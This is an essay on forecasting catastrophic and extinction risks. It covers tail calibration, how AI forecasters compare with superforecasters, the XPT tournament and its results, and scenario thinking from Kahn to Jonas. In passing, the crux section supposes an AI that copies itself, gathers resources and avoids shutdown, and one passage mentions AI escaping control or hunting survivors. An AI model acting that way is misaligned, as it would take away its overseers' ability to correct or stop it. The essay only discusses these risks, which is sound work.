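The Brier and logarithmic scores are both *proper* scoring rules, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. But no proper rule is a reliable guide to whether a forecast has the right tail, meaning the right probabilities for extreme outcomes. Brehmer and Strokorb proved this in 2019 for forecasts of quantities, such as tomorrow's rainfall, in which the forecaster gives a probability to every possible amount. They showed that for any proper scoring rule, some forecasts with the wrong tail have an expected score as close as one likes to that of a perfect forecast.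 Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) describe this result in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* and prove that using several scoring rules together doesn't solve the problem.

Enough data may still separate a particular bad forecast from a perfect one, because the theorem doesn't imply that their scores are equal. But no fixed amount of data is enough for every bad forecast. Similarly, lowering the floor at which G stops can make the gap between F and G as small as one likes.

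Allen and colleagues propose checking forecasts of extreme outcomes separately. The analyst picks a high threshold, such as 15 mm of rain in a day, and checks whether outcomes exceed it as often as the forecasts implied and by the right amounts. To check the amounts, the analyst finds where each extreme day's rainfall fell within the range of extreme values that the forecast allowed for. If the forecasts are sound, these positions spread evenly across the range. If they bunch near the top, the forecasts underestimated how heavy extreme rain would be. The analyst then repeats both checks at higher and higher thresholds. Forecasts that continue to pass have *tail calibration*.

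They tried this on 81,548 one-day-ahead forecasts for 112 weather stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. Two of the forecasting methods corrected the same weather model and differed mainly in the shape of the curve they fitted to its output. One used a logistic curve, which has a thin tail, and the other used a curve designed for extreme values. The logistic forecasts were about 1% more accurate on the usual overall score and would have passed an ordinary calibration check, but they seriously underestimated heavy rain. The extreme-value forecasts did much better in the tail, though they too failed some of the formal tests. Choosing between the two by overall score would therefore have meant picking the method that was worse at predicting heavy rain.

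This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that a strong overall record can conceal bad judgement about extremes, and it shows that the fault can be detected when there are enough extremes to examine. A threshold of 15 mm was roughly the 99.5th percentile of past rainfall, which would leave about 400 days above it in a dataset of this size. Allen and colleagues note that the threshold has to be high enough to count as extreme but low enough to leave data beyond it. An analyst could run the same checks on forecasts of deaths from epidemics or wars, if forecasters gave a full range of outcomes for hundreds of them. The checks would give some evidence about forecasts of events as bad as the worst in the data, but no direct evidence about forecasts of far worse events.

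### Judging forecasters on nearer questions

Even if nobody can score forecasts of extinction, we may be able to score the same people on a subject closer to it than elections, such as AI progress. A product manager at Metaculus made this case in a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. Someone who is repeatedly surprised by AI progress deserves less trust when they dismiss its dangers as hype. A group that is usually right about the pace of progress probably has a good understanding of what drives it.

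The reply also argues that stating probabilities lets people see how differently they would react to the same news. In its example, one person puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and another at 10%. Then an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate of extinction risk to one in a thousand. The second, who had given it an 80% chance, raises theirs only to 10.2%.

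The first person's numbers are inconsistent. If the attack had a 1% chance of happening and would raise the risk to one in a thousand, the risk beforehand was at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the stated figure. An event with a 1% chance can't raise a consistent forecaster's estimate more than a hundredfold. The mistake supports the reply, because it shows how we can use a question that will resolve to find an error in an estimate for one that never will.

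Narayanan and Kapoor, like their opponents, accept that skill in predicting AI milestones is measurable and is evidence of skill in predicting later ones. They deny that this skill carries over to predicting extinction, and their argument is the stronger one. A forecaster could be right about every new capability and still be wrong about whether machines with those capabilities would escape control, or whether anyone would stop them. Checking forecasters' beliefs for consistency doesn't show who is right either, since perfectly consistent beliefs can lead to a probability of one in a million or of 10%. Questions that resolve sooner can test some of the steps in an argument about extinction, which is useful when two people disagree about those steps.

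The record on AI milestones also shows that good general forecasters aren't necessarily good at forecasting AI progress. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year, which it did.

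One possible explanation is that the usual method, which starts from past frequencies and adjusts slightly, works badly in a field changing this fast. Some experts told Alexander that there may be nothing to explain, because a 5% event should happen one time in twenty and all the misses on AI could come from the same mistake. If they are right, the dozens of wrong forecasts about AI milestones amount to little more than one independent observation.

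### AI forecasters

By late 2026, AI systems forecast about as well as the best human teams on ordinary tournament questions. Metaculus regularly pits a team of its professional forecasters against a team of the best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the ten professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, though four of them outscored every bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. In early September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to humans and machines, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

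ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is more controversial. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI also became the first AI model to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute cautioned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and that its method for comparing those predictions with newer AI forecasts becomes less reliable over time.

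Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had worked largely alone in July 2024 and barely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. It also objected that some of the market questions were about things anyone can look up in a database, such as whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup. Its most serious objection was that the AI systems might simply be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for each question, and the forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

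*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a reanalysis of 423,396 resolved market forecasts, supports the worry about copying, but most human rivals come out no better in it. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been shown and, after correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating the price, and the superforecasters had seen the prices too. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 on its index when they had the price, slightly less than the 70.9 they would have got by repeating it. Without the price they scored 51.5, compared with 50 for always answering 50%.

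Good Judgment has a financial interest in the outcome, but its complaint about the old human baseline is sound. The complaint doesn't apply to Metaculus, which recruits people afresh for each round and also finds the two sides roughly equal. The evidence for parity on short-range questions therefore doesn't depend on ForecastBench.

AI forecasters are useful for studying rare events because they can answer so many questions. Dominus counts only 57 resolved market questions for the superforecasters, compared with up to 3,076 for AI entries. We can learn almost nothing about chances of 1% from 57 questions, because on average fewer than one such event would occur. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. By the 10/*q* rule, those roughly 1,500 questions are more than enough to compare forecasters on chances of a few per cent. Most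 contests are much smaller. Metaculus, for example, scored its bots on 297 questions in spring 2026.

AI systems could therefore soon have measured track records on probabilities of 1% or even 0.1%, which no human forecaster has. An AI system could also answer ten million questions about one-in-a-million events, but someone would have to find ten million such events whose outcomes will soon be known. Accident records and insurance claims are the obvious sources, but they cover so many past cases that the forecaster mostly needs to look up the right base rate. A high score on those questions would show that the system is good at using base rates, which helps least with events that have no such records.

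The Forecasting Research Institute already uses AI systems to forecast catastrophes. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which takes the median forecast of four leading models. In September 2026 these were its probabilities for an event that kills at least 10% of humanity:

| | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
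|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |
| Caused by AI | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The institute cites the models' results on ForecastBench as a reason to take these numbers seriously. But those results come from questions that resolve quickly, and by the 10/*q* rule, testing forecasts of around 0.04% a year would take about 25,000 years. The models' records also don't show which estimate of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 is best. The models' estimates range from 1.5% to 7.5%, while a panel of human experts who answered a similar question gave 2%.

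AIRO also asks about much smaller disasters, such as AI-related incidents that cause 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) counts this among AIRO's advantages, because people can observe smaller losses and may learn something from them about larger ones. Smaller losses would also help to identify bad forecasters. A model would lose credibility if it predicted several such incidents by 2030 and none occurred, or if it all but ruled them out and three occurred. But the inference from small disasters to large ones holds only if the same causes produce both. For instance, incidents in which criminals misuse AI might become common without revealing much about whether an AI system could take control from humans.

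AI may do more to solve the problem of testing long-range forecasts. Astral Codex Ten describes an ideal experiment in which researchers remove all of an AI system's knowledge of recent events and ask it to forecast them. A model that knew nothing about events after 1950 could make thousands of forecasts about the following 50 years, and researchers could score them right away instead of waiting 25 years for results, as Tetlock did. They could also include many rare events, from coups to reactor accidents, and check whether the model's small probabilities were accurate. But humanity survived that period, so the test would include no cases of human extinction.

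## What happened when forecasters were asked about extinction directly?

Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction, so the XPT aimed to collect such forecasts under good conditions and see whether people who disagreed could persuade each other. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run it, describes its origins in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six. Many people quoted Ord's figures, but they were one person's judgement, and Karger could find no systematic survey to compare them with.

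### How the tournament worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Roughly half were superforecasters and half were experts, mostly on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate change. (The organisers' accounts conflict on the exact split. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives the reverse. The second version fits better with Hadshar's tables, in which 88 superforecasters answer the questions about AI.)

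Every participant estimated the chance of extinction and of catastrophe (more than 10% of humans dying within five years) from several causes by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Extinction meant the world's population falling below 5,000, so the definition allowed for a few survivors. Participants also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-term questions, on subjects such as spending on AI.

The forecasters began by working alone. Next they discussed and revised their forecasts in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. In the fourth and last stage, each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants explained their reasoning throughout, and wrote more than five million words.

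The organisers set aside money to pay forecasters in 2024 and 2030 for accurate forecasts of events due by those years. They also gave cash prizes to people whose teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful. Neither reward makes anyone more careful about forecasts for 2100. Paying for accuracy in 2100 would not help much either, because nobody could collect the money after an extinction and hardly anyone would work harder now for ten dollars in 78 years.

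### Paying people to predict each other

For these distant questions the organisers used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic version. The organiser splits people with good records into two separate teams and pays each person for coming close to the other team's median forecast, so the forecasts can be scored within days instead of decades. Each forecaster should reason that the people on the other team are able and trying to be accurate, so the best way to guess their answer is to work out the right one.

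In the same paper, Karger and colleagues explain how this could go wrong. Suppose three people must forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could win by all building careful models and answering 500 million, but they could also win by all doing a quick web search and answering 100 million, or by all answering zero. The lazy answers no longer win if everyone knows that at least one of the three always builds a careful model, which is why Karger and colleagues want forecasters with a reputation for effort.

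They tested the method on about 1,500 members of the public, using questions that would soon resolve. A third simply gave forecasts, a third were paid for accuracy, and a third were paid for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unpaid group. The method can therefore make people try as hard as ordinary scoring does, at least on questions that superforecasters are good at.

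A shared error is a more serious problem. If all the forecasters put a risk at 1% when it is really 10%, they all get perfect scores, and anyone who notices the mistake loses money by correcting it. Karger and colleagues reply that it makes little sense to expect bias from people with strong track records. Those records come from questions about elections, prices and the like, so the reply assumes that forecasting skill transfers to extinction, which is the point in dispute. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call such scores a "silver standard" and recommend treating them warily, as imperfect proxies for accuracy.

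XPT participants gave their own probabilities and then predicted the answers of superforecasters and of experts. Only the predictions of other people's answers earned a reciprocal score, and the published results are mainly participants' own probabilities. Participants therefore had no financial reason to move their own probabilities towards the crowd's, but they also had no direct financial reason to make them accurate.

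Hadshar reports that the people with the best reciprocal scores, meaning those who best predicted other people's forecasts, gave lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, but for the five with the best scores it was 0.24%. Among superforecasters, the median was 0.38% overall and 0.088% for the top 16. If reciprocal scores measure good judgement, this is a reason to prefer the lower estimates. However, superforecasters were no better than experts at predicting experts' forecasts. They scored higher only because they were better at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known and talked to for years.

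### What the two groups predicted

These are the median forecasts at the end of the tournament. For particular causes, the experts are those who specialise in that subject.

| By 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
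| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes other than disease | 0.004% | 0.004% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. These rankings are compatible. People in bunkers and on remote islands would probably survive a nuclear war, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that an AI could hunt down survivors.

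The groups agreed almost exactly about asteroids and other natural hazards. Karger had wondered beforehand whether experts would exaggerate every small probability, and takes this agreement as evidence that they don't. That seems right, but both groups could start from the same geological and astronomical records. No such records exist for AI, so their agreement about natural hazards is little help in deciding who is right about AI.

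The size of the disagreement about AI also depends heavily on the date.

| Chance of extinction caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' | 200 | 37 | 8 |

Individual forecasts differed far more than the groups' medians, which were sixfold apart. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, converted the forecasts into yearly risks. When these are compounded over the 78 years to 2100, the middle 90% of forecasts of extinction from any cause range from about one in 100,000 to about 49%. For extinction caused by AI, the range is from about one in a million to 37%. These ranges leave out people who answered exactly zero. Five people, all superforecasters, did so for extinction from any cause.

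The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. They may have a general view of how fragile the world is, or a gloomy temperament, and Karger concedes that the data can't distinguish between the two. The correlation could also be reasonable, because someone who expects AI to make biological weapons easier to build should raise their estimates for both AI and pandemics.

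### Why so few people changed their minds

The organisers had hoped that four months of argument would bring the groups closer together. The experts' median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times as high, compared with twelve times at the start. Even this modest convergence may not be the result of persuasion, because 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out, and news about AI safety may have influenced those who stayed.

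Participants partly blame the format. In an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, says the discussion was spread thinly over 59 questions and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who thought it was a mystery how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. That objection weakened after McCluskey pointed the person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation.

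Other participants, commenting on the institute's announcement, remember long waits for replies to written comments. One spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, thought some were excellent and others were like two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. In one type of exchange, an expert cited Ord's estimates and a superforecaster replied that these were only one philosopher's opinion.

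Selection could explain why the groups started so far apart. The organisers recruited experts partly through their own professional networks, and about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people treat extinction risk as a priority, compared with only 9% of superforecasters. One commenter on the announcement says that an expert who agrees to spend months debating the end of the world is probably more open than most to unusual ideas. But selection could also have narrowed the gap. Karger says that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part, and that three superforecasters declined because they thought the risks weren't real. If those three were typical of the superforecasters who stayed away, superforecasters as a whole would have given even lower estimates.

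Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, favour a psychological explanation, that participants looked for support for what they already believed. If they had weighed the evidence impartially, their views should have moved closer together. People would be especially prone to this bias on questions so distant that their forecasts will never be checked against the answer. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

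The second finding suggests a bias, since people often assume that others think as they do. But the first has a simpler explanation. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it surpasses humans has no reason to make unusual forecasts about the next two years.

Differences in knowledge may also contribute to the disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, reports that those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the arguments may make people worried, but worried people also have more reason to learn about them, and the survey doesn't show which came first. Differences in values seem to matter less. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses what prominent optimists and pessimists said about AI on a popular podcast and concludes that they disagree mainly about cause and effect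 and about what will happen, rather than about what is good.

### A longer argument between fewer people

To test whether the XPT's participants had just needed more time on fewer questions, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people in April and May 2023 to discuss only AI. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts. Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and people in effective altruism had suggested them. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on written discussion and video calls, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

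At the start, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.10%, and the concerned group's was 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Six of the concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the remaining disagreement.

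The researchers then looked for *cruxes*, questions with answers due by 2030 that would change people's forecasts for 2100. Participants estimated how likely each answer was and what they would believe after learning it. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of participants who disagreed, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

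That figure is an average over both possible answers, and the sceptics gave a "yes" only about a 1% chance. If the answer were yes, their estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1%. They found theoretical arguments unconvincing but said a demonstration would change their estimate. Progress in most ordinary AI abilities, and AI's effects on the economy over the next few years, would have changed either side's estimates much less.

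The groups agreed about the more distant future. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental work. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, and the concerned group 40%. This question included outcomes milder than extinction, such as the loss of half the population or widespread misery, which partly explains the agreement. But the groups differed widely on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

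Much of the dispute is therefore about when AI will become dangerous, which fits the fall in the XPT's ratios from 200 for 2030 to 8 for 2100. The two groups' timetables rest on different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group began from what happened to large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived. No event due by 2030 was likely to change either group's starting point.

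### Percentages and odds

The institute also asked several hundred members of the public about the same risks. Their median answers were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between the superforecasters' figures and the experts'.

The researchers then asked the same people again, this time for odds such as "1 in 1,000", after showing them a list of known probabilities that included some very rare events. The median for human extinction fell from 5% to one in 15 million, and for extinction caused by AI from 2% to one in 30 million. The first figure fell by a factor of 750,000, although nobody had given them new information about extinction.

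Neither set of answers deserves much trust. People who think in percentages may treat 1% as the smallest number and choose something near it to mean "very unlikely". Karger mentions an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%. But the list of rare events pushed people toward lower numbers. When the researchers removed the lowest probabilities from it, several people chose the lowest one left, apparently because they meant "as unlikely as anything you can name" and had no particular number in mind.

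A list of known probabilities can help people estimate a risk when a true figure exists. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Her first guess was below one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning is about one in 300,000, she raised her guess to one in 70,000, because she guessed that sting allergies kill slightly more people than lightning does. That was close to the true figure of around one in 50,000. With extinction, nobody knows which familiar risk is the right comparison.

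As of the September 2024 interview, the institute had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the experts had already settled on a view and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Superforecasters did go below 1% when answering in percentages, putting extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%. Another commenter replied that the effect could be a thousand times smaller than it was for the public and still change the estimates enormously. Until someone runs the experiment, we won't know whether a median such as 3% partly reflects how the question was asked.

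### The first 38 results

On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a small gap that chance could easily explain. Superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than a sample of the educated public, whose typical score would have been around the third percentile of XPT participants.

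Individual forecasters were less accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, enough to suggest a small lead over the no-change rule but not over the trend rule.

This is a reason to report medians for extinction too, but a median is better than the individual forecasts only when their errors are in different directions. On some questions, almost all the forecasters were wrong in the same direction. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, but the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

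The organisers also examined whether forecasters' accuracy was related to how worried they were about extinction. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of the long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The strength of this null result depends first on the number of forecasters. With about 160, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.16 in either direction to be unlikely to arise by chance. The researchers would almost certainly have noticed a close relationship between people's scores on these questions and their views on extinction.

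It also depends on how well the scores measure skill, and here 38 questions are few. Most people didn't answer all of them, and every score is a mixture of skill and luck. Luck dilutes a correlation as follows:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores due to skill)

Suppose that the true correlation between forecasting skill and lower estimates of extinction risk is 0.4, and that skill accounts for a fifth of the variation in scores. The expected correlation in the data would then be only about 0.18, and a study of 160 people would fail to find a significant result nearly four times in ten. The data therefore count against a strong link between skill and views on extinction, but a moderate one in either direction could still exist.

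The result does weaken one argument for the lower estimates. In 2023, people with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk, which suggested that better forecasters might be less worried. Two years later, greater accuracy about real events was not associated with lower estimates.

### Does underestimating AI progress mean underestimating AI risk?

The groups did differ on AI. Four of the resolved questions were about AI capabilities. Three were about how high AI systems would score by fixed dates on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading (QuALITY), and the fourth was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils. AI did better on all four than most participants had expected. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

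| | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios. But all four largely stem from the rapid improvement of large language models, so the combined evidence is probably closer in strength to a single result. That still favours the experts, as does a question about the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024, for which superforecasters predicted $35 million and experts $65 million. Astral Codex Ten cites a leak that put the cost of training GPT-4, released in March 2023, at $63 million.

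Underestimating AI progress does not necessarily mean that superforecasters also underestimated the danger. The probability of extinction from AI depends on the chance that very capable AI arrives in time and the chance that such AI kills everyone. Faster progress raises the first chance, but most superforecasters were already confident that such AI would arrive in time. Their median date for advanced AI was 2060, only 14 years after the experts'.

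A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that by 2070 there would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour entirely. Under that assumption, the median chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who took part, and from 2% to 6% among the experts. The superforecasters' estimate was therefore still lower than the experts' had been without the assumption. This suggests that most of the disagreement is about what would happen after AGI arrived. The superforecasters were more confident that people would learn to make such systems safe, or would refuse to use dangerous ones.

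Beliefs about progress and danger were only loosely related within the groups as well. The third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried made similar short-term forecasts.

A better argument is that both low estimates may have come from assuming that the world changes slowly. Someone who assumes this will underestimate how fast AI improves, and may for the same reason underestimate how suddenly it could become dangerous. The climate questions are evidence against the idea that forecasts of slower change are generally too low, because the experts there also expected faster change than the superforecasters did but were less accurate. The climate experts were mostly different people from the AI experts, but the comparison suggests that specialists may expect rapid change in their own field whether or not it is coming.

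Superforecasters' record on AI is therefore a good reason not to defer to them about the speed of AI progress. It is also a reason to raise their estimate of extinction from AI somewhat, perhaps towards the 1% they gave on the assumption of AGI by 2070. Justifying the experts' higher figure would also require an argument, beyond test scores, about what advanced AI would do.

One of the questions due in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

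### Forecasts since 2022

The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, so its forecasts of AI risk may already be out of date. The institute contacted a few of the forecasters again in May 2023, and Astral Codex Ten reports that most of them had not changed their minds. Metaculus users, however, raised their estimates between summer 2022 and summer 2023, from 6% to 15% for a catastrophe caused by AI and from 30% to 38% for a catastrophe from any cause. Metaculus may attract people who already worry about catastrophes, which would explain why its users' estimate for any cause started so far above the superforecasters' 9%.

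More recent estimates are hard to compare with the originals. The expert panel that the institute compares with its AI forecasters gave a 2% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050. In the XPT, AI experts had given 5% and superforecasters 0.73%. Different people answered a differently worded question, so the lower figure isn't evidence that experts have become less worried.

The Forecasting Research Institute has also studied forecasts of a much smaller disaster. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely humans were to cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI had acquired several new abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory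 problems. Forecasters again underestimated AI, as most of the panel didn't expect it to pass that virology test until after 2030, although it had already done so.

A later experiment came closer than a written test to measuring whether AI can help someone make a virus. The organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial in a real laboratory and found that AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether novices completed a core set of biological tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that superforecasters predicted the trial's results more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology, the opposite of what happened with the AI benchmarks.

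After seeing the results and one another's forecasts, most people slightly lowered their estimates for 2028, and the estimates moved noticeably closer together, more than those in the XPT did in four months. Unlike the XPT participants, these forecasters had a new experimental result to react to, although some may simply have moved towards the group. They also said that if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, they would expect the risk of a human-caused epidemic to double.

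An epidemic of this size would still be far smaller than a catastrophe as the XPT defines it, which requires about 800 million deaths. The outcome in 2028 also won't show whether 0.3% was the right figure, because almost everyone on the panel expects a year without such an epidemic.

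## Must unintended catastrophes be imagined before they can be prevented?

XPT participants could forecast pandemics, nuclear war and AI because somebody had already thought of those dangers and the organisers had put them on the list. While planning such tournaments in 2022, Karger and colleagues warned that forecasting the early signs of a disaster helps only if forecasters are watching the right signs. They wanted to reward people who invent good questions, since existing tournaments reward only those who answer them well.

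Inventing questions for forecasters matters most for disasters that nobody intends. People usually learn to control a danger after it has harmed them a few times, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. An accident also involves no plan that others might discover in advance, as they may with an attack. Forecasters can't estimate the chance of a particular accident until someone has described it, so someone has to work out how things could go wrong before there is any evidence that they will.

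This argument supports searching for scenarios, but it isn't evidence that any particular scenario is likely. A physicist can sensibly spend months investigating one and then dismiss it.

The argument also doesn't cover every danger, because many technologies fail on a small scale first. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice and accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half the vaccinated ones. Whether or not anyone had foreseen the accident, others could learn from it that a similar change might make human smallpox deadlier. Imagining a failure in advance is indispensable only when it could be irrecoverable and no smaller failure is likely to come first.

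### Kahn, Jonas, Clarke and Bostrom

Bostrom gives the best-known version of the argument about learning from experience. Humanity's long experience of dangerous animals, car crashes, epidemics and industrial accidents such as Chernobyl has shaped people's attitudes to risk, but existential risks are too new to have done so. "We have not evolved mechanisms, either biologically or culturally, for managing such risks," Bostrom writes. Bostrom also notes that imagining a danger isn't enough to prevent it, since people predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union and it happened anyway.

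Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, had defended this kind of thinking forty years earlier. In 1960 he published a book on how a thermonuclear war might start, how to make one less likely and how to cope with the results. Many critics objected more to the book's existence than to its contents. Kahn replied in *In Defense of Thinking* (1962) that refusing to discuss a danger can make it more likely. He gave the example of Victorian England, where a taboo on discussing forced prostitution helped it continue. Kahn wanted people to ask how likely an accidental war was, and what life would be like after an attack on fifty American cities.

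Kahn did not think that studying the worst outcome meant expecting it. "Nor should we overestimate and assume the worst is inevitable," he wrote. He argued that people who do so stop preparing, give in too easily or start a war to get it over with. Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* credits him with developing scenario planning, a method of preparing for several possible futures, and says he didn't believe anyone could predict which would happen.

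Some of Kahn's critics accepted that experts should study nuclear war but wanted them to do it in secret. Kahn thought that citizens of a democracy needed the information. His view is harder to defend when describing an accident could help someone cause it deliberately. Bostrom was worried that the mousepox researchers had published their work quickly and openly. Karger and colleagues want tournament organisers to screen out questions that would help attackers more than defenders.

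Hans Jonas, a German-born American philosopher, argued that we have a duty to imagine disasters. Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, sums this up as "What we cannot know, we must imagine and fear." Jonas was less concerned with nuclear war, which people fear without being told to, than with slow damage from rising production, consumption and population. Nobody instinctively fears for people who will live centuries from now. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, explains that Jonas therefore thought we must first imagine what could happen to them, and then make ourselves care enough to act.

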